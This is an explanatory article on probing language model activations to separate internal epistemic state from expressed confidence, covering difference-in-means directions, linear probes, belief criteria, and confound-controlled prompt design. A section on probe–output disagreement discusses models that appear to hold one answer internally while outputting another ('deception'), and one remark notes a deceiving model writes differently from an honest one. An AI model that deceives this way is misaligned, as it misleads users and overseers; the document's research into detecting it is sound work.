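# Separating a language model's internal epistemic state from the words that express it

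## Activations, probes and the words a model produces

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates, one piece at a time, what text comes next. Its output contains statements of fact and remarks about those statements, such as "I'm fairly sure", "90% confident" or "I don't know". Researchers have looked for signs of what a model treats as true, or how likely its answer is to be right, in the numbers it computes while producing its output. A model's *epistemic state* is whatever inside it represents these things, whether or not the output mentions them. *Expression* is what the model outputs about that state. The two can conflict, and the main difficulty is telling which of them a given measurement reflects.

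Take the question "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" The novel is an invention. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, set it beside the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*, as a case where a model should decline to answer. Suppose the model does reply "I don't know", and suppose its internal numbers differ between the two questions. Several things could account for the difference:

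- The model holds no stored fact that links this title to an author.
- The title itself is unfamiliar, whatever the model may or may not hold about it.
- Training has left the model with a habit of declining questions that look like this one.
- The numbers prepare the words "I don't know", and would look the same whatever had led to those words.

A language model that recognises a person's name usually has other information about that person, but not always. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that leads it to decline to answer by default, and a representation of known names that suppresses this circuit. When the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, this representation can still suppress the circuit, and the model invents an answer.

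### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example "Mike Trout plays for the", which it treats as five tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates every vector using only information from that token and the tokens before it, so the vector for "plays" can contain information from "Mike" and "Trout" but not from "for". After the final layer, the model uses the vector for "the" to assign a probability to every possible next token, and "Angels" might be among the most probable.

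Each layer mostly adds to a vector instead of replacing it, so each token position has a running sum, called the *residual stream*, that passes from layer to layer. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position. Qwen3-4B, the small open model that Itai and colleagues mainly study, has 36 layers, and each vector has 2,560 numbers. A ten-token question therefore produces 360 vectors, and the researcher has to choose among them.

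The choice of token and layer affects what researchers can find. Itai and colleagues read the vector at the final token of the question, which can contain information from everything before it and is the point from which the model begins its reply. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, read the last token of the name instead. In their example "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", the vector at "Brown" cannot contain anything from "born", so any information it holds about the player is present before the question is complete. The layer matters for a similar reason. Itai and colleagues note that earlier work on refusal left out the late layers to avoid directions that merely reflect the output tokens. This is the last of the four explanations above, and a careless choice of layer makes it more likely.

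### From activations to a direction

A *direction* is a vector in the space of activations along which some property is said to vary. The simplest way to get one is to take the *difference in means*, which is the average activation for one class of inputs minus the average for the other.

$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}^{-}$$

If activations are vectors of only two numbers, and average (4, 1) for questions about invented novels and (1, 2) for questions about real ones, the direction is the difference, (3, −1). A new activation's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The activation (4, 0) scores 12 and (0, 2) scores −2, so the first looks more like those for invented novels. The direction also reflects any other average difference between the two classes, in topic, length or phrasing. This is why researchers like to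 use *contrast pairs*, two inputs meant to differ in only one property.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a label from activations. A *linear probe* weights the entries of the activation, adds a constant, and squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If **w** is (3, −1), *b* is −5 and the activation is (2, 0), the sum is 1 and *p* is about 0.73. The weights **w** are again a direction, but they are fitted to reproduce the labels. This makes a probe more flexible than a difference in means, but also more likely to mislead. A linear probe with 2,560 weights and fewer examples than that can usually fit any labelling, even a random one, so only its score on examples kept out of training is informative.

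The usual score is the *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher value than a random negative one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-})$$

If two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative cases score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive case scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance level is 0.5, and a lower value means the ranking is reversed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten does not change it. *Calibration* is a separate property. Among the answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% are right.

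All of this only observes the model. *Steering* changes it, by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + m\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the direction scaled to length one. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (1, 0) and *m* = 3, the activation (2, 2) becomes (5, 2), and the later layers compute from the new value. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B along a direction that is active on unfamiliar names, which they had found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many rarely active components. The push was about twice the length of the activation. On 100 questions about entities unknown to the model, refusals rose to almost 100%, and the same push made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. This shows that the direction can cause refusals, but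 not whether the model now represents the player as unknown or has only moved closer to declining.

### What a probe might predict

"Uncertainty" can refer to quite different measurements, and these can diverge widely. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models, "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" The answer is Idaho. The example below uses made-up figures for a hypothetical model that replies, "I think it was Texas."

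| Quantity | How to obtain it | On the rodeo question |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Compare the answer with the answer key | Wrong |
| Answer evidence | Take the calibrated probability of the answer's tokens | 0.40 for Texas |
| Accuracy over repeated samples | Draw 30 answers and count the right ones | 6 of 30, or 0.20 |
| Self-judgement | Ask separately whether "Texas" is correct | "True", with probability 0.65 |
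| Stated confidence | Ask for a number | 90% |
| Hedging | Read the wording | "I think" |
| Abstention | See whether the model declines to answer | No |

If one researcher labels this example "uncertain" because of the hedge and another labels it "certain" because of the 90%, they will train different probes on the same activation. Adding the instruction "If you are not sure, say so and stop" may change whether the model abstains without changing the facts it has stored about rodeo.

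Correctness and accuracy over samples need an answer key, and neither is a pure measure of knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a counterexample in which a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks integers at random, it will be right about three quarters of the time. Answer evidence can also mislead, because a model may spread its probability over several wordings of one answer ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"), so that no single wording looks likely. Stated confidence, hedging and abstention are all forms of expression. Self-judgement falls between expression and the other measures, because it is another output from a separate prompt but concerns the answer directly.

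In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy on the same questions, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence computed from token probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and calibrated token confidence. In all four models, each measure helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other, so abstention is a poor proxy for either one. Stated confidence was the worse predictor of whether the answer was right, but that ranking is not settled. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the choice of measurement can change which of the two looks better, even for identical answers.

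### The first attempts

The idea that a model might hold usable information about its own reliability took shape in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried two ways of extracting it. In one, they showed a model a question with an answer it had produced and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They called the probability the model gave to "(A)" P(True). Answers that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, rated above 0.5 were correct much more often than its answers overall, though the probabilities were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. Researchers still use this kind of self-judgement, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) examines when it improves on the plain likelihood of the answer.

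The other approach left out the proposed answer and trained a predictor of P(IK), the probability that "I know". The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". After training on trivia, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.606 on a story-completion task. On arithmetic it ranked questions very well (0.928), but its probabilities were poorly calibrated until arithmetic was added to the training data. It gave the rodeo question 18%, which rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. This rise is encouraging because the predictor had not been trained on questions with articles attached. But the training adjusted the entire model along with the predictor, so a good score does not show that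 the original model already held this information in a form that could be read directly.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on a model's activations without changing the model. The classifier was a small nonlinear network, not a linear probe. They used 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For most topics, they started with a table of facts and made false sentences by taking a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. When OPT-6.7b itself was given a few labelled examples and asked to judge the sentences, its accuracy was about 54%. This appeared to show a gap between what a model holds internally and what it outputs, and Azaria and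 Mitchell said their method targeted the model's "internal belief".

They also showed why raw probability is not a reliable measure of truth. OPT-6.7b gives "Humans don't need water" a probability several hundred thousand times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", mostly because the false sentence is shorter and uses more common words. The classifier labeled both correctly. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, its accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and rose to about 71% after they raised the threshold for calling a sentence true.

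### Predicting a label and identifying a property

A probe that predicts a label shows that the activations contain something correlated with the label, but not what that something is. To test whether their classifier was just memorising its training data, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels. The classifier fitted 62.5% of the training data with shuffled labels and 86.4% with the real ones, which is strong evidence that the activations contain some real pattern. But any property that lines up with truth across the six topics in their dataset would pass this test equally well.

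Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe might pick up "true and commonly believed", "true and contains no negation", or "true or asserted in textbooks" instead of truth. Each would score very well on data where it coincides with truth. They compare the probe to a forecaster who relies entirely on an uncle who is always wrong about stocks, and predicts the opposite of whatever he says. The forecasts are accurate and come from the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he thinks. Training a probe can similarly recombine any information in the activations to reduce the probe's error. The probe's output would count as the model's belief only if the model also used the same information to produce its answers, which is one of several criteria that philosophers have proposed.

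Kadavath and colleagues raised the same problem for P(IK), which might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than whether this particular model can answer it. They compared two models, A and B, of the same design but with different training text, on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average score was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. The scores therefore reflect something specific to each model, but only slightly. In a second test, a predictor built from B forecast A's successes as well as one built from A (an AUROC of 0.863 in both cases), although the predictor built from B had a small advantage in forecasting B's successes. Much of what P(IK) measures could well be general difficulty.

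The problem is worse for Starlight Reverie. If a training set mixes invented and real novels, and the model declines every invented title and answers every real one, then "no stored fact", "unfamiliar title", "about to decline" and "about to output *I don't know*" all give the same label to every example. This is called *aliasing*, and a probe's accuracy on such data can't show which of these properties it detects, however high the accuracy is. (A *confound* is any property that varies with the label, perfectly or not, and could explain a probe's success.) A *conflict case*, an example on which two interpretations of the probe predict opposite results, can separate them. For example, one could instruct the model to reply "I don't know" to everything and then ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. Activation along a direction that tracks a missing fact should stay low, because the model has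 this fact, while activation along a direction that prepares the words should rise.

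## Stating what the direction is supposed to measure

The *Pride and Prejudice* test works only if the researcher has written down both interpretations beforehand. Suppose she looks for an "uncertainty direction", gets a good AUROC, and only then finds that the score rises when she instructs the model to reply "I don't know". She could conclude that the direction tracks expression, or she could decide that the instruction made the model uncertain about what to write and count the result as a success.

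A ten-token question gives 360 activations to choose from, so three possible labels (wrong, hedged, declined) already allow 1,080 probes. Some of them will probably score well by luck, and it is easy to decide afterwards what the best one measures. What the probe is supposed to measure also affects where to look, since a judgement about a particular answer, such as "Texas", is more likely to show up after the model has processed that answer than at the end of the question.

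### Four criteria for a belief

If the direction is supposed to measure belief, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and then uses that tag to produce its output.

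*Accuracy* means that the probe's readings are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the facts. The reasoning is that true beliefs ought to explain part of the model's success. Philosophers similarly assume that a speaker of an unknown language is right about obvious things, like whether it is raining. But the test data can include only settled, unambiguous claims, which excludes ones like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct." An accurate probe could therefore be tracking some other property that coincides with truth on the claims tested. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on negated versions of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 37% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training data.

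*Coherence* means that the readings are consistent with one another. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should score about the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on compound sentences. A researcher can check all this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should still add up to 1.

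This makes coherence attractive as a training signal. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe on statements paired with their negations. If the probe outputs $p^{+}$ for the statement and $p^{-}$ for the negation, training minimises

$$L = (1 - p^{+} - p^{-})^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The squared bracket penalises pairs that do not add up to 1, and the minimum stops the probe from returning 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of just 0.0001. But a probe can get the same loss by returning 0.99 for every sentence without "not" and 0.01 for every sentence with it. This is more or less what Levinstein and Herrmann found in LLaMA 30b. At the fourth-last layer, their probe averaged 0.990 on plain sentences and 0.012 on negated ones, and its accuracy on truth was 57%. Burns and colleagues had normalised the activations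 to prevent this, and the same normalisation did not help here. There is a more general obstacle too. For any property *P* of a sentence *x*,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

so "true and commonly believed" passes this test just as well as "true".

*Uniformity* means that a single way of decoding works across subjects. A model that stored truth along the same line for cities and arithmetic, but with the sign flipped, would not meet this requirement, because a researcher would need to know the subject before reading the value. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic. A model could track truth in a different way for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them off in a new subject. They see weak evidence against uniformity in work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction of truth can differ between affirmative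 and negated statements about cities. Uniformity also leaves open what the direction represents, since a direction for the word "not" might work equally well for cities, plants and medicines.

*Use* means that the model draws on the representation, as one draws on a belief, when it produces text. In one of their examples, the prompt describes someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, that would be evidence of use. A change in output is not enough by itself, since the steering by Ferrando and colleagues also changed the output reliably, by producing refusals. It is hard to specify how a belief should affect the output when so little is known about the rest of the model's computation. For example, a model that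 is trying to deceive someone benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but it will write something quite different.

A representation that meets all four criteria might still be an *acceptance* rather than a belief, as Friedman and Duede (2026) suggest in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer might accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. Acceptances guide behaviour, can occur in many domains and are somewhat coherent, so they could also meet the criteria. Philosophers tell beliefs and acceptances apart by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while an acceptance can shift with the practical stakes. To test a probe this way, researchers would hold the evidence fixed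 and vary the stakes. Friedman and Duede think that current probing methods are too coarse to distinguish the two, and that researchers need to observe behaviour across many settings.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The four criteria assume that a belief is something inside the model, and some philosophers reject this. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that deep architecture is irrelevant to belief. He holds that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, along with transitional cognitive states that he ultimately explains in the same terms. On this view, believing that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* consists of being disposed to say so, to look under A in a bookshop, to be surprised by another name on the cover, and so on.

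Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, also raises the problem of specifying which representations play the causal role of a belief. The same problem arises with probes. If a dozen layers each yield a direction that predicts truth and changes the model's answers, it is unclear which direction would be the belief. He also claims that dispositions handle in-between cases better. A model that names Austen under one phrasing of a question and Charlotte Brontë under another might be such a case. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue against his account.

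Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many theories of belief need no internal representation, but they give practical reasons for looking inside a language model. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Its behaviour is also more limited than a person's, while researchers can inspect and edit every activation. The argument from limited behaviour has weakened since 2024, because models now carry out long tasks as agents, though this behaviour may not amount to stable dispositions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concluded that language models have robust internal representations but left open whether they have robust dispositions to act. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, offer one way to study this. They have models choose between two profiles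 with graded attributes, and compare the attribute a model names as most important with its choices.

The disagreement matters most when a probe and the model's behaviour conflict. Suppose a probe classifies a claim as true, but the model denies it under every phrasing, in every role and whatever the stakes. The model may still believe the claim if beliefs are internal representations, but it does not if beliefs are dispositions, in which case the probe is measuring something other than belief.

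### Testing the four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single *attention heads*, which move information between token positions. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed these models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training on diverse data produced directions consistent across domains, which is evidence of uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for individual heads.

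This is much stronger evidence than accuracy alone, but it doesn't fully support the paper's title. The directions are only moderately coherent, so they may still partly follow wording, which is how the earlier probes failed. Steering shows that the directions affect behaviour, but a direction for readiness to assert something would do that too. The directions' uniformity also depends on diverse training data. That is weaker evidence than a direction learned on one subject working on others, because a probe fitted to many subjects can pick up any confound they share. Mendozza and Søgaard tie their conclusion to certain accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly holds that anything that plays a belief's basic causal role is a belief. Someone who holds such a view has good reason to accept the title, and others can still accept that the models have truth-sensitive directions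 with causal effects without attributing beliefs to them.

### Choosing the label

Whatever the target is, the researcher needs a label or number for each example. Correct answers are the easiest labels to get, but they describe the world, not the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The sentence is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training may have no information either way. Including the sentence trains the probe to match the researcher's label, regardless of what the model believes.

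Accuracy over repeated samples depends on both the model and the answer key. It is a good measure of the chance that the model's next answer will be correct, but a poor measure of what the model has stored, because a model may store a fact and hardly ever produce it.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a measure for this second target. For a question *q*, they take a set *A* of correct answers and a set *W* of plausible wrong ones. They then choose a function *S* that scores answers using information from the model, and define knowledge as the share of correct–wrong pairs that *S* puts in the right order:

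$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so *K* is much like an AUROC computed within a single question. An *external* scoring function can use only the model's token probabilities, while an *internal* one can also use its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal function gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external function.

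One of their questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B was most likely to generate "BMW", and ranking the answers by their probability put the correct one first in only three pairs, so *K* was 0.375. P(True), the self-judgement measure from Kadavath and colleagues, got five pairs right, and a linear probe on the activations got all eight.

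The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They compared the probe with three external functions: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe beat all three for every model and every type of question. Its average *K* was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external function, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate.

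Ranking answers to the same question removes confounds such as the question's topic and difficulty, because a probe that detects only these will give every candidate the same score and get no pairs right. Training can bring these confounds back, however. If researchers label a model's own answers as right or wrong, the right ones will come mostly from questions it knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so the probe may learn to recognise known questions instead of correct answers. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues trained mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing its usual, correct answer with a wrong one sampled with more randomness. The correct answer in each pair is usually also the likelier one, so the probe could learn likelihood instead. But in 7.2% of cases the probe put a very unlikely answer first, which makes it hard to believe that likelihood is the full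 explanation.

The result still does not establish hidden belief, because the definition covers every possible external function and the study tested only three. It also doesn't clearly meet the criterion of use, since the more thoroughly a fact is hidden, the less evidence there is that the model uses it. In the extreme cases, the probe ranks the answers perfectly, but the model seems to use almost none of this information to answer the question. The model may use it elsewhere, but a researcher who wants to call it a belief would need to show where.

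### Statements the model knows nothing about

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that labeling every statement true or false leaves no place for what the model does not know. In their scheme, a statement is true for the model if the model's stored knowledge supports it above some threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation above a threshold, and neither if both fall short. With both thresholds at 0.7, for example, a statement would be neither if its support were 0.2 and its negation's were 0.3.

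Researchers tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, including invented ones such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented ones as true or false, even with an added procedure that let the probes return "neither". The researchers then trained separate probes for true, false and neither. The "true" and "false" directions did not point opposite ways, as they would if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line. By one measure, they spanned nearly two dimensions (1.93, where a single line would give about 1).

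Support of 0.2 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation does not add up to 1, so these numbers are not coherent as ordinary probabilities. One solution is to distinguish how likely a statement is from how much information supports that estimate. "This fair coin will land heads" and the sentence about Staakess might both deserve 0.5, but only the estimate for the coin is based on any knowledge of the subject. An "uncertainty" direction could track either quantity, so the researcher should say which one she means. A probe's output of 0.5 doesn't show which quantity the direction tracks, because it may also mean that the probe can't distinguish true statements from false ones.

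In the invented statements, a name like "Staakess" is both a place the model has no information about and an unfamiliar string of letters, so a probe for "neither" may be detecting strange names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their synthetic statements need more validation, and suggest more natural examples, such as statements from after the model's training period.

### When the probe and the output disagree

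Suppose the researcher has fixed the target and trained an accurate probe, and it contradicts what the model outputs. It is tempting to say that the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, give the example "Is Sting a police officer?", to which a model gave "yes" a high probability while a probe on its activations favoured "no". They distinguish three patterns that can make a probe look better than the output:

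- *Confabulation*: the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- *Deception*: the output is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

They tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on general yes–no questions, science exam questions and true-or-false claims. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. On the science questions, GPT-J's outputs were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each carried some information the other lacked. Confident contradictions between the probe and the outputs were rare on the science and yes–no questions.

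"Deception" was common only on the true-or-false claims, where GPT-J's outputs were 50.4% accurate, about chance. The probe was 71.0% accurate there, so it also made many errors. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format and thought a better one would probably have changed these results substantially. In that case, much of the apparent deception would come from a badly posed question. Even a confident contradiction is only a pattern in two sets of probabilities. The researchers describe it as necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

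The comparison between probe and output is also uneven, because the probe learns from labelled examples and the model gets only a prompt. Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question–answer pairs. Its outputs then beat the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the true-or-false claims, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 on the yes–no questions. The gap in *Inside-Out* also needs cautious interpretation, because its probe had 2,000 training questions and the external functions had no training.

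### Rival readings of an "uncertainty" direction

In the table below, the target is how likely the model's answer is to be right, measured by its accuracy over many samples. A direction that separates invented novels from famous ones could be tracking this or any of the eight rival properties in the left-hand column. Each row gives a case where the target and the rival predict different scores. A "high" score means that the direction indicates uncertainty. If a case involves an instruction, the researcher should measure accuracy on the same question without it. Each case tests only one rival, so a direction that passes the hedging test may still be tracking familiarity.

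| Rival reading | Case that separates it from the target | Score if it tracks the target | Score if it tracks the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer evidence: how probable the chosen answer's tokens are | A well-known answer that the model words in many different ways | Low | High |
| Familiarity: whether the model recognises the name | A famous person and an obscure fact about them that the model gets wrong | High | Low |
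| Difficulty: how hard the question is for models in general | A question that this model reliably gets right and similar models get wrong | Low | High |
| Self-judgement: whether the model rates its answer as correct | A question it nearly always gets right, although it rates the answer false when asked separately | Low | High |
| Commitment: readiness to stand by an answer | A question it usually gets wrong, with an instruction to pick one answer and defend it | High | Low |
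| Hedging: cautious wording | A well-known fact, with an instruction to begin every answer with "I think" | Low | High |
| Refusal: preparing to decline | A well-known fact that the instructions forbid the model to give | Low | High |
| Topic: the subject of the question | Known and unknown facts on the same topic | High only for the unknown facts | About the same for both |

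## Building prompt pairs that differ in knowledge and little else

Topic is the easiest of these confounds to introduce by accident. If a researcher uses one dataset for questions the model can answer and another for questions it can't, the two sets will usually also differ in subject, length and style. Much of the work of finding a direction is therefore choosing the prompts.

### How other differences enter the direction

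Suppose that each activation is a fixed baseline **b**, plus some amount $a_i$ of each property *i* along its own unit-length direction $\mathbf{u}_i$, plus random variation:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i a_i \mathbf{u}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

This linear picture is only an approximation, but it shows where the trouble comes from. Averaging each class and subtracting cancels the baseline, and with enough prompts the random part nearly vanishes. This leaves

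$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_i \Delta_i \mathbf{u}_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}$$

The direction therefore includes every property whose average differs between the classes, in proportion to the difference. Collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't fix this, because it reduces only the random error.

For example, suppose that only three properties matter, that their directions are at right angles, and that the classes differ by 1 in epistemic state, 3 in phrasing and 2 in topic. The *cosine* of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the difference in means and the state direction is

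$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+3^2+2^2}} \approx 0.27$$

If the researcher rewrites the prompts so that they no longer differ in topic and differ in phrasing by only 0.5, the cosine rises to $1/\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}$, or about 0.89.

Accuracy on the training pairs may not change. If the random variation is small, both directions rank every "unknown" prompt above every "known" one, in the old data and in the new. They rank prompts differently when knowledge and phrasing conflict. For example, one question might have a missing fact and ordinary phrasing, (1, 0, 0), while another is one the model can answer but is phrased like the unknown class, (0, 1, 0). The first direction, (1, 3, 2), gives them scores of 1 and 3, so the question the model can answer looks more uncertain. The second, (1, 0.5, 0), gives 1 and 0.5, which is the right order.

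In a real model, the property directions need not be at right angles. If the phrasing direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the state direction, a shift of 3 along the phrasing direction also adds 1.5 along the state direction, even if the two classes do not differ in state.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found something similar in Gemma 2 2B. They compared 50 questions about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") with 50 about real ones, and computed a first direction as the difference in means. They built a second from the model's output weights by contrasting cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". Both directions separated the two sets of questions almost perfectly, but their cosine similarity was only 0.11. Adding the first direction made the model refuse less often and invent more,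 the opposite of what one would expect from a direction for invented entities. The researchers think this direction reflected differences in prompt structure.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) proposes a signal-to-noise ratio that can detect a noisy direction but not this kind of contamination. The ratio is the squared length of the difference in means divided by the total variance within the classes. In tests on artificial activations with a known true direction, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. But the other features in those tests were just noise and did not shift between the classes. A confound does shift, which makes the ratio larger. In the example above, with equal variance within the classes, the ratio would be about 11 times higher for the contaminated data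 (14 against 1.25).

### Choosing the prompts and the activations

The first thing to control is where each class of prompts comes from. SelfAware and KUQ are two benchmarks that combine answerable questions with questions nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" The answerable questions come from trivia-like datasets, and the unanswerable ones were written separately. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on weighted word counts alone, which reached an AUROC of 0.94 on each benchmark. The same kind of classifier failed on two datasets of closely matched pairs (0.24 and 0.48). In one of these, MuSiQue, every question appears in both classes, and the unanswerable version replaces one necessary paragraph with the most similar paragraph that lacks the answer. Using one source for both classes rules out differences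 in genre and dataset style, though the classes may still differ in phrasing.

A shared template, such as "Who wrote the novel ___?", removes most of the remaining differences between the two classes by giving them the same wording and the same relation between the thing named and the answer. It also reduces noise in the direction, because unpaired questions differ in topic, and with a few dozen questions per class these differences will not cancel exactly.

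One template is still a narrow basis for a general claim. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He asked "Who is ___?" about athletes, writers and musicians, and "What is ___?" about cities. He used each wording for both famous and invented names, so the wording alone didn't show which kind a name was. Even so, some probes trained on people did much worse on cities. When he used "What do you know about ___?" for both writers and cities, the AUROC of probes trained on writers and tested on cities returned to at least 0.999. A researcher could use several templates, each with both famous and invented names.

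The comparison now depends on what fills the slot. Invented names tend to break into more tokens, and in Brzezinka's data, token count alone separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 for the smaller models. In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), he selected invented names that kept this AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57. Names can also differ in the magnitude of the vector that represents them before any layer has processed it, and Galeone and colleagues could classify 83% of their questions from that magnitude.

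Invented names may also be real. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) used Pythia models, whose training text is public, and searched that text for samples of their real and invented names. Depending on the relation, the median real name occurred 112 to 1,989 times, and the median invented name 0 to 2 times. They had asked for invented names that suggest a similar background, such as an Australian-sounding name in place of an Australian cyclist's, which keeps nationality from becoming a clue.

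Activations at the last token of the name are the most susceptible to the effects of odd spelling, as Brzezinka notes, so his main results use the last token of the prompt. But activations there may also reflect the upcoming reply. Srinivas and colleagues could predict from the name's last token whether the name was real or invented, and from the token just before the answer whether the answer would be specific ("Victoria") or generic ("a region in Australia"). Reporting both positions is sensible because a signal that appears only at the end of the prompt is more likely to concern the reply, although it may also depend on information that comes after the name.

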